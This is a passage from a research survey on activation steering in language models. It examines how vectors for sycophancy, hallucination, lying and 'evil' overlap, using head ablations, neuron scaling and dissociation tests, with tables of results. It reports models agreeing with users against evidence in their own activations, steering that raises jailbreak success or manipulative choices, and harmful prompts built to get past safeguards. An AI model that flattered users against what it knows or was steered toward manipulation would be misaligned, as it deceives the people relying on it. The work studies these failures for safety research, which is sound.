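The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied across tests. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench ended where it had started, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

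### Overlap, damage or the judge

Steering with one vector can change the score for another trait because the two directions overlap, because the vector damages the model in general, or because the judge is scoring something other than the second trait.

General damage is the easiest of these to check. Tang and colleagues found that coherence did not fall and that accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the strength of a vector. Damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for their drop in attack success. The low entanglement with reasoning in *SteeringSafety* is similar evidence. However, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, reports that some conditions on Qwen degraded at the highest strengths, where changes in behaviour are hard to tell apart from a collapse of the model. The study avoids this problem by choosing the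 strength on a separate set of questions.

Siu and colleagues discarded any steering setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the target prompts, which usually reduced entanglement compared with steering every prompt without the filter. This reduction is useful to developers, but it isn't evidence about how much the traits overlap, because the vector is inactive on most of the other tests.

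Even if a steered model passes tests of coherence and knowledge, its behavior may have changed in a way that any large disturbance to its activations would cause. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested for this with random and shuffled-label vectors. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they used neither. Tang and colleagues did not compare their results with those from adding a random vector during training.

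Reversing the sign of the vector is another control. Let $b(\alpha)$ be the score for trait $b$ when researchers steer with the vector for trait $a$ at strength $\alpha$. The effect then has two parts:

$$\text{directional} = \frac{b(\alpha) - b(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{symmetric} = \frac{b(\alpha) + b(-\alpha)}{2} - b(0)$$

Overlap should contribute mainly to the directional part of the change, since subtracting the vector should do the opposite of adding it. Damage should contribute mainly to the symmetric part, because a push in either direction can break the model. Suppose sycophancy scores 40 without steering, 30 when researchers add the evil vector and 46 when they subtract it. The directional part is half the difference between the two steered scores, or −8, and the symmetric part is the remaining −2 of the 10-point drop, so most of the drop depends on the direction. The method fails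 for a trait that already scores near zero, as evil does in most chat models, because the score can't fall any further.

To test for overlap itself, researchers can remove from $v_a$ its component along $v_b$ and steer with what remains:

$$v_a' = v_a - \frac{v_a \cdot v_b}{\lVert v_b\rVert^2}\, v_b$$

If trait $a$ still responds and the side effect on $b$ disappears, the shared component was probably responsible. If the side effect persists, it may arise in later layers. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that entanglement comes from superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap slightly. Their experiments don't test this.

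The judge is harder to rule out, because the definitions of the traits overlap. In *SteeringSafety*, the judge scores sycophancy by whether the chatbot shows "even slight dishonesty" to reinforce the user's views. A model that became more deceptive could therefore receive a higher sycophancy score without flattering anyone more. The judge was GPT-4o, and its agreement with human annotators on this family of tests averages 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A different judge, used for refusal, reaches 0.92. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, although it was also one of the two models they were studying. On a third model, its scores for evil, hallucination and sycophancy followed curves similar to GPT-4.1-mini's, but two judges can share the same bias. A more direct check would be to give the judge texts written to show one trait but not the other, and see whether both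 scores rise.

Automatic scoring without a judge can also mislead. Siu and colleagues asked models to choose between two political statements. Llama gave no valid answer 67% of the time, Gemma 35% and Qwen 0.1%. Siu and colleagues measured political views as the share of left-leaning answers, which would have counted an invalid answer as a move to the right, so they switched to comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options.

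## Components shared by sycophancy, lying and hallucination

Steering a model towards one trait can change another, but steering tests don't show which parts of the model the two traits share. Two studies examine those parts directly. One compares sycophancy with lying, and the other starts from hallucination and tests several kinds of compliance.

### Attention heads for agreeing and for lying

Every transformer layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head weights the current and earlier tokens, combines information from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether the heads that matter for sycophancy also matter for lying, using three tasks with pairs of contrasting prompts:

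- In the sycophancy task, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. The answer is wrong in one prompt and right in the other.
- In factual evaluation, the prompt asks whether a statement is true or false. The paper calls this "factual lying", although the model only has to judge the statement.
- In instructed lying, one prompt tells the model to lie and gives it a wrong answer to assert, while the other tells it to answer truthfully.

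Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differs between the two prompts. If $\bar{o}_h^+$ and $\bar{o}_h^-$ are the average vectors that head $h$ adds to the residual stream under each prompt, measured at the last token before the model replies, its importance is

$$w_h = \lVert \bar{o}_h^+ - \bar{o}_h^- \rVert$$

Each task gives a ranking of all $N$ heads. Pandey computed the rank correlation between two tasks and counted how many heads appear in the top $K$ of both, with $K$ about $\sqrt{N}$. Two random lists of $K$ heads would share about one head on average ($K^2/N$). The table shows the seven models tested on all three tasks.

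| Model | Heads in top list | Shared by sycophancy and factual evaluation | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying | Rank correlation, sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40 | 16 | 10 | 0.89 |
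| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 | 0.87 |

The rank correlations between sycophancy and instructed lying are all high (0.73 to 0.93), but the overlap among top heads ranges from 10 of 40 in Phi-4 to 25 of 34 in Qwen3-8B. The correlation can be high even when the overlap is small because it covers every head, and 1,560 of Phi-4's 1,600 heads are outside the top 40. Some heads probably also respond more than others to almost any change in a prompt, which would produce a correlation even between unrelated tasks.

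For the same reason, an overlap of one head is too low a baseline. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy shared 5 of its top 15 heads with a factual task that involved no judgment of correctness and only 6 with instructed lying, so the overlap with lying is little evidence of a specific link. The 13 heads it shared with factual evaluation are much better evidence that those two tasks are linked. The 25 heads that sycophancy and instructed lying shared in Qwen3-8B are also much better evidence of a link, if that model's baseline is similar.

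However, the overlap with factual evaluation is partly a result of the design. In both tasks, the two prompts differ in whether a stated answer is right, and neither contrast depends on the model's reply. The top "sycophancy" heads are therefore the ones that react when a user is wrong, whether or not the model then agrees.

Other ways of choosing heads may pick out different ones. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how accurately a classifier can detect sycophancy from their output. In Gemma-3, the 32 highest-ranked heads attend mainly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user disagrees. Pandey's top shared heads in Gemma-2-2B attend to punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong.

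### What happens when the heads are silenced

A high rank shows that a head responds to a difference between prompts, but not that it affects the answer. To test this, Pandey set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model then agreed with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%, so these heads reduce Gemma's agreement with mistaken users. Zeroing the shared heads shifted the model's preference for agreeing by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for other heads with equally large output weights. In Mistral-7B, the shifts were 0.45 for the shared heads and 0.31 for the others, so the shared heads there had little effect beyond that of the other heads.

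Silencing these heads barely changed Gemma's accuracy on true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. But if Gemma relied on them to recognise false statements in both tasks, silencing them should have lowered its accuracy. The model must have other ways to judge an isolated statement, which weakens the claim that one circuit serves both tasks.

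Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B had the opposite effect, reducing its agreement with wrong users from 100% to 39%. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions stayed at 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so this result can't show that the model kept its knowledge.

Activation patching is a more precise test. Researchers copy one head's output from a run where the user is right into a run where the user is wrong, and measure how the answer shifts. Pandey ranked heads this way in three models, for sycophancy and for factual evaluation. The top 15 for each had 10 heads in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap in Llama is still well above the roughly 0.2 heads expected by chance, but much smaller than the 21 of 32 that the simpler ranking gave for the same model. The two kinds of ranking correlated at only 0.41 to 0.61.

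Path patching measures the effect of one head on another, or on the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 216 connections correlated at 0.97 or more between any two of the three tasks. In Phi-4, the correlations were at least 0.988, and patching from the shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the difference between the two runs on every task. The heads that Phi-4 shares between tasks thus seem to account for most of this difference, although they number only 10 in 40. However, the correlations cover only connections that the tasks have in common.

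In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the shared heads' output with its average had no clear effect on sycophancy. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since other heads may be able to take over. But removing the whole sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 percentage points.

### Whether the model registers the error

The paper's title claims that models know the user is wrong when they agree, which is a stronger claim than that the behaviors share heads. The head rankings can't establish this because they average over all the prompts. Gemma-2-2B agrees with wrong users only 28% of the time, so the error signal could come mostly from cases where it corrects them.

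Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with every wrong user in the held-out set. Pandey trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell wrong users from right ones, then applied it to plain statements. The classifier scored a random false statement above a random true one 85% of the time. The model's activations therefore contain information about whether the user is right, even though it agrees with users who are wrong. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. Pandey says that "lying" in the paper refers to such a signal, not to intent.

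Pandey also decoded the model's leaning towards agreement at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic cases was largest before the final layer. Pandey interprets this as the model working out the correct answer and then overriding it, but the gap would also be large if the sycophantic cases already leaned towards agreement at that point. Evidence of an override would require the sycophantic cases to favour disagreement before shifting to agreement. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap did not peak before the final layer.

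The signal seems to survive training against sycophancy. When Pandey used DPO to discourage Mistral-7B from agreeing with wrong users, agreement fell from 28% to 2%, while the classifier's performance on plain statements fell only from 0.844 to 0.836. From Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which differ only in post-training, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, and the number of shared top heads fell from 57 to 51 of 72.

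### Neurons that predict hallucination

After attention, each layer has a feed-forward step with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are unusually active when a model states something false.

They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. GPT-4o marked the words that gave the answer. For each neuron $j$ and token $t$, they then measured the neuron's share of the feed-forward output:

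$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

Here $h_t$ is the output of the whole feed-forward step and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part from neuron $j$. Gao and colleagues averaged these shares over tokens and used them to train a classifier to distinguish the answer words of wrong responses from everything else, with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, which make up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model.

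On new trivia answers, classifiers using these neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They usually also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about invented things. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right 43% of the time on questions about invented things, compared with 51% for random neurons.

However, the procedure seems to pick a few neurons from a much larger group, so those particular neurons are not special. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure in Gemma 3 4B and found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with neurons the classifier had left out. When they trained the classifier with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, it gave the most weight to a mostly different set.

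It is also unclear how general the signal is. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. On average, the classifiers ranked a random error above a random correct answer 78% of the time on the task used for training, but 56% of the time on the others. However, the tasks included classifying financial sentiment and finding vulnerable code, where an error is a misclassification rather than an invented fact. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions and found better transfer, at 63% to 87%.

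### Four kinds of compliance

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0, which silences them, and 3. They measured how often the model went along with four kinds of prompt:

- an invalid premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- a misleading context, where a passage contains false information and the model has to answer from it
- user scepticism, where the user responds to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
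- a harmful instruction in a template designed to get past the model's safeguards

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 to 3 adds about 9 points for the smaller models and 7 for the larger ones. The increase was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, giving in to scepticism first became more common and then less common as the factor rose.

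Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, a model hallucinates because the user expects an answer, and it gives up a correct answer because the user seems to want a different one. This would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that a hallucination vector can affect compliance with harmful requests. It fits less well with Siu and colleagues' finding that steering hallucination had little effect on social behaviours.

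### Over-compliance or worse judgment

Changing these neurons may instead only make the model worse at reasoning. It would then miss more false premises and change more of its correct answers without being any more sycophantic.

General damage does not explain the results well. Amplifying and silencing the neurons should both cause it, yet silencing them generally reduced compliance. In the misleading-context test, the model complies by picking the answer that the passage supports. A model that had become worse at reading would do this less often, but compliance rose.

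*Perturbation Probing* (2026) provides further evidence that amplifying neurons need not impair judgment. Qwen3-4B corrected 36 of 50 wrong premises, up from 22, when the activity of ten sycophancy-related neurons was doubled. The effect of amplification evidently depends on which neurons are amplified. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control for their classifiers but don't describe one for their scaling tests, where it would be just as useful.

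Results from Cavus and colleagues give the over-compliance account less support. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2% when they silenced the H-Neurons and to 49.0% when they doubled the neurons' activity. The earlier formula for separating directional from symmetric effects gives a directional part of 0.9 points and a symmetric part of −1.5, so most of the change looks like mild damage. Accuracy with random neurons from the same layers was 48.2%. The scoring also counts refusals as wrong, so silencing the neurons could have lowered accuracy by making the model more cautious. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability and say they can't rule out a loss of it.

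Alternatively, the neurons may weaken the model's critical checking and leave its other abilities intact. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes sycophancy this way, based mostly on experiments on Gemma2-2B. Components that it associates with self-regulation and detecting contradictions were more active in independent responses than in sycophantic ones. All four of Gao and colleagues' tests count only cases where complying is wrong, so they can't distinguish a greater willingness to comply from a poorer ability to tell when to comply.

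Adding cases where the user is right would separate them. Let $H$ be the rate at which the model accepts valid corrections and $F$ the rate at which it accepts invalid ones. Psychologists measure discrimination as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a model accepts 60% of valid corrections and 20% of invalid ones, so that $d'$ is about 1.1. If amplifying the neurons raises these rates to 80% and 40%, $d'$ is unchanged and the model has only become more compliant. If the rates become 60% and 40%, $d'$ falls to about 0.5 and the model has become worse at telling the two apart.

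### Steering both traits in medical question answering

If hallucination and sycophancy came from one tendency to comply, they should be hard to control separately. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) built separate controls for the two in MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B. The models answer questions about a patient's record while the user insists on something the record contradicts.

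For each behaviour, the researchers wrote pairs of replies to the same question, one that was faithful to the record and one that wasn't. They found the attention heads whose output best distinguished the two replies, kept those whose removal reduced the behaviour, and computed a steering direction for each. Two detectors, one for false claims and one for pressure from the user, determine how strongly each control acts on a given turn.

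Tripathi and colleagues score the separation between the two controls from 0 to 100. The circuit score measures how little the sets of heads overlap, and the causal score measures how little steering one behaviour changes the other. The overall score also includes the separation of the directions and of the subspaces they span.

| Model | Circuit | Causal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 97.6 | 79.3 | 87.0 |
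| Gemma-3-12B | 85.7 | 50.0 | 77.3 |

MedGemma uses almost entirely different heads for the two behaviours. Gemma-3-12B also uses mostly different heads, but steering one behaviour still affects the other, perhaps because later layers combine the heads' outputs.

A high circuit score should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose that each behaviour uses 20 of a model's 1,000 heads and that the two sets share 3. Measured as a percentage, the overlap is only 15%, so the sets look almost completely separate. Pandey would report the same overlap as more than seven times the 0.4 heads expected by chance. The medical study and Pandey's may therefore disagree less than their descriptions suggest.

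Hallucination and sycophancy differ little in this study. In one hallucination example, the user says that the record lists a different hospital service and that the model's answer is wrong. In the matching sycophancy example, the user makes the same false claim and tells the model to agree. Both controls teach the model to reject a user's claim, but an ordinary hallucination can occur without any false claim from the user. Some of the leakage in Gemma-3-12B may come from this similarity.

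Over 600 sequences of increasingly insistent questions, steering made MedGemma hold out longer in 551 and give in sooner in 12. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 487 and 48. Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether steering had made the models stubborn, by giving them a wrong earlier answer and asking them to check the record again. In 100 cases, MedGemma twice rejected information that was in the record, and Gemma-3-12B never did. The over-compliance account needs to be tested this way, because the test includes cases where the user is right.

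### Shared parts and different directions

Two traits can use the same heads and still have different trait vectors. A difference of means in the residual stream is the sum of the differences contributed by each component:

$$v_t = \sum_h \Delta_{h,t} + \text{other contributions}$$

where $\Delta_{h,t}$ is the change in head $h$'s output for trait $t$. Pandey ranks heads by the length of $\Delta_{h,t}$, while a cosine also depends on its direction. If a head contributes $(3,0)$ to one trait vector and $(0,3)$ to another, it is equally important for both, but its two contributions are perpendicular. Heads can do this because their output has many dimensions, 256 in MedGemma, and depends on the tokens they read.

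A single neuron always writes along the same line, but a group of neurons can contribute to different directions if their relative activity differs. If one neuron writes along $(1,0)$ and another along $(0,1)$, activities of 3 and 1 give the vector $(3,1)$, while activities of 1 and −3 give the perpendicular vector $(1,-3)$. Gao and colleagues scaled all the H-Neurons by the same factor, which doesn't show whether these neurons contribute to hallucination and sycophancy in the same proportions.

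Pandey found that many of the heads involved in factual sycophancy are also involved when a model agrees with a user's contested opinion, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza. In Qwen3-8B, 23 heads ranked in the top 34 for opinions, for sycophancy and for factual evaluation. But the directions for opinion and factual correctness were different, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14 in every model tested. Silencing the heads common to all three had small effects on agreement with opinions, increasing it in some models and reducing it in others.

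The directions for sycophancy and factual evaluation are more alike, with cosines from 0.44 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.73 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With shuffled labels, the 95th-percentile cosines in the same models were 0.38 and 0.49, so the excess over chance is modest, especially in Llama. These cosines can't replace the missing one between persona vectors for sycophancy and deception either, because Pandey's sycophancy direction represents the user being wrong rather than the model being agreeable. Removing it from Gemma-2-27B raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100%, whereas removing a persona vector for sycophancy should lower it.

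Sycophancy about facts seems related to lying because the model's activations can contain evidence against what it says. Agreeing with a user's opinion lacks this connection because there is no fact to misstate. Sycophancy and hallucination may instead share a tendency to give the user the answer they seem to want, even if the model has no information that the answer is false. Sycophancy could therefore resemble both lying and hallucination even if lying and hallucination don't resemble each other. If the sycophancy vector had a cosine of 0.5 with each of the other two vectors, the cosine between those two could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

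## Traits that come apart when tested

Sycophancy may be several separate behaviours. A sycophantic model may repeat a false claim, side with the user on a matter of taste, or call the user brilliant. If each behaviour has its own direction, the cosine between a sycophancy vector and a vector for evil or deception depends on which behaviours the sycophancy vector was built from.

### Agreement and praise

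*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) compares three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement is repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement is repeating a true one, and sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the claim is true. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, a reply that calls the user brilliant and gives the answer as 5 shows both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. The prompts introduce the user as a professor, so praise for simple arithmetic can't be sincere.

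The researchers used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim, so ignorance doesn't explain the wrong answers. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-of-means vector at the last token of the reply, contrasting replies that showed the behaviour with all the others. They repeated this for nine sets of arithmetic problems and factual statements, then took the main axis of the nine vectors for each behaviour.

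In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the vectors for sycophantic and genuine agreement is about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It falls to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rises somewhat after layer 30. The vector for praise has a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

The cosine could fall from 0.99 to 0.07 even if the model represents only one kind of agreement. Suppose it represents whether a reply agrees with the user along a direction $g$, and whether its answer is correct along a perpendicular direction $u$. Agreeing adds $g$ to the activation and disagreeing subtracts it, while a correct answer adds $u$ and an incorrect one subtracts it. If all four combinations are equally common, the vector for sycophantic agreement is proportional to $g - u$ and the vector for genuine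 agreement to $g + u$. As in the earlier example of honesty and dishonesty, the cosine then depends only on the relative lengths of $g$ and $u$. It is 0.99 when $u$ is 7% as long as $g$, and 0.07 when it is 93% as long. The vectors could therefore separate because the model works out in its middle layers whether the answer is right, while it represents agreement in a single way throughout. As this account predicts, classifying the activations in the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B confused only 42 of 20,000 disagreements with agreement, but barely distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement.

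Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models with each vector. The table shows the change in the target behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Vector | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
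| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These results support treating praise and agreement as separate traits, although the test of praise is artificial. The model completed a sentence beginning "you are", and a classifier scored the adjective it chose.

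The evidence for two kinds of agreement is weaker because the agreement rates were at or near their limits before steering. The model could answer every question correctly, so it agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers therefore added the vector for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. A single agreement vector would have given the same results. Adding it would increase agreement with false claims but could not raise agreement with true ones, and subtracting it would reduce agreement with true claims but could barely lower agreement with false ones.

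A test on TruthfulQA avoids this problem because both rates could rise or fall. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic vector lowered agreement with misinformation by 4.5 points and agreement with true claims by 0.2. Adding the genuine vector raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and agreement with misinformation by 0.9. These effects are small even though the coefficient was eight times as large as in the main test, but they are better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can change separately.

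The separation was less consistent in longer conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief. The sycophantic vector made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector. But both vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 for the sycophantic vector and 0.10 for the genuine one.

### Facts and opinions

Sycophancy about facts may also be separate from sycophancy about opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the two in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They used double dissociation, a test from the study of brain injuries in which two abilities count as separate if one patient has lost only the first and another has lost only the second. The equivalent in a language model is a pair of interventions that each change a different behaviour without affecting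 the other.

In the conversations Baez and colleagues used, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and a scripted assistant reply corrects or questions it. The user objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study writes the next reply. Baez and colleagues labelled these replies with GPT-5, which agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample. They made a vector for each kind of sycophancy and used each vector to steer both kinds. The table shows how much the sycophancy rate changed, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest steering strengths.

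| Model | Kind of sycophancy | With its own vector | With the other vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the vectors for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions each work about equally well for both kinds, and the cosine between them is 0.84. In Llama, the vectors transfer much less well, and the cosine is −0.11. Classifiers trained on the activations show the same difference between the models. In Gemma, the classifier trained on facts ranked a random sycophantic reply about an opinion above a random non-sycophantic one 91% of the time, compared with 93% for the classifier trained on opinions. In Llama, the figures were 61% and 92%.

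Wording could explain part of Gemma's result. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 97% on facts and 91% on opinions, close to the 98% and 93% scored using activations. In the paper's examples, Gemma concedes in nearly the same words whether the subject is the Nile or museum curation, first telling the user they are right to object. The two vectors could be similar because both represent this stock apology.

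The result for Llama isn't a full double dissociation, because each vector still changed the other kind of sycophancy. The vectors had a cosine of −0.11 at the steered layer, so their overlap there can't explain a range of 19 points. The effect might arise in later layers, or any vector of that strength might produce some of it. Baez and colleagues don't report a comparison with random vectors. They also steered Gemma at layer 18 and Llama at layer 10. Depth could explain some of the difference between the models, since the agreement vectors in Qwen3-30B went from nearly identical to nearly perpendicular within 15 layers.

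If the difference is real, "sycophancy vector" means something different in each model. The sum of two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each of them. This is 0.96 in Gemma, so a vector made from both kinds of example would represent either kind well, but it is only 0.67 in Llama. A low cosine between evil and sycophancy in Llama could therefore hold for only one kind of sycophancy, and it would not predict the cosine in Gemma.

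Steering Llama with two separate vectors also reduced sycophancy more than steering with one combined vector. Without spoiling the replies, Baez and colleagues could lower the rate to 9% for facts and 7% for opinions with two vectors, compared with 11% and 14% with one. But two vectors with separate strengths give more settings to choose from, so some improvement was likely anyway.

### What separability and angles can show

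In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided sycophancy by motive. They had Gemma-2-9B respond to 948 situations involving social pressure while playing a character who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They subtracted from each activation the activation for the same situation with a neutral, honest character. A linear classifier identified the character perfectly from these differences from layer 14 onwards. A language model that read only the replies picked the correct character out of five 57.8% of the time.

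Jain and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a family of distinct modes. But at layer 18, the average shifts for the three characters have cosines of 0.63 to 0.87 with each other, which suggests they have a lot in common. A classifier can separate otherwise similar groups by using a small difference between them. Baez and colleagues also distinguished factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly in Gemma, where the two vectors nearly coincide.

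The classifier may also have recognised the characters' different system prompts. It still reached 96.7% when the situation alone created the pressure, but situations that invite flattery also differ in wording from those that threaten conflict. Jain and colleagues did not test whether steering can turn one mode into another. They propose that ordinary sycophancy vectors capture the axis common to all three modes, which would explain why one vector can control sycophancy without distinguishing its forms. The characters' text differed most clearly in flattery, which the judge scored at 0.82 for the approval-seeking character and 0.52 for the conflict-avoiding one. This difference is consistent with the separation of praise from agreement.

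Low cosines can also be misleading, because two vectors with a low cosine can still affect the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* steered two models with vectors for playing a sceptic, a judge or a devil's advocate. These vectors had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value with a vector built from examples of sycophancy, but their average reduction in sycophancy was 68% of that vector's in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

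In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average. The three roles reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the activations in any direction. The strongest evidence that two behaviours are separate is therefore selective steering in both directions, with starting rates that leave room for either behaviour to rise or fall.

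### A search for the decision to give in

Vennemeyer and Baez and their colleagues read the activations at the end of a reply, after the model has given in or held firm. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a capitulation direction at the last token before the reply. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged each answer with four scripted objections, each in a separate conversation. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 41.8% of the time, and Llama did so 43.1% of the time.

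In a pilot with 26 switches and 26 refusals to switch, the difference of means ranked a random switch above a random refusal 53% of the time, close to chance, when the researchers tested it on questions they had left out. The figure was 81% when they tested it on the same conversations they had used to compute it.

This happens because each example is part of the average it is compared with. If activations vary equally in $d$ directions and each class has $m$ examples, a difference of means separates pure noise by about $\sqrt{2d/m}$ standard deviations when tested on the examples used to compute it. With $m = 26$, only 20 such directions would produce the 81%. Vectors made from few examples need this check before anyone compares their angles.

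With all the data, the best accuracy on held-out questions was 58.2% in Qwen and 54.8% in Llama, below the 70% that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. Shuffling the labels gave chance thresholds of 57.4% for Qwen and 58.1% for Llama, so Qwen's result was barely above its threshold and Llama's was below. The same method was 100% accurate at detecting whether the user had objected at all, which shows that it can find a strong direction when one exists.

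Even the faint signal in Qwen may not represent a tendency to give in. When a model switches its answer to a question in one case and keeps it in another, the two cases must follow different objections, so the vector could partly represent the objection. "Are you sure?" made Qwen switch more often than an emotional appeal did (49.7% against 37.7%), while in Llama the emotional appeal worked better (52.4% against 37.8%). If different kinds of pressure act through different directions, averaging over them would weaken each one.

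The null result applies to two very small models and one position in the text. It is compatible with the vectors that Baez and colleagues found, because a direction can identify a reply as a capitulation even if no direction predicts the capitulation before the reply starts. Still, the result makes it less safe to assume that a sycophancy vector measures a disposition already active when the model starts to write.

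### Exploitation without deception

Evil may also have parts that change separately. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ is how active the feature is. Most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one activation. Raising $f_i$ steers the model by adding a multiple of $d_i$, a direction from the dictionary, to the activation.

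Berg and Lulla had the model respond twice to each of 140 statements from questionnaires on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They then chose the three features that best distinguished the manipulative responses from the kind ones. These features are labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

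They then gave the steered model 12 everyday situations and had it answer with a number from 1 to 5, where higher means a darker choice. The average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. They report this as an effect of 10.6 standard deviations, but the standard deviation comes from five runs of the same questions and is tiny. The rise itself is less than a fifth of the scale. It was also uneven:

| Choice | Type of behaviour | Unsteered | Steered |
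|---|---|---|---|
| Report a colleague's error for personal gain | Exploitation | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Let a useful misunderstanding persist | Exploitation | 2.0 | 3.6 |
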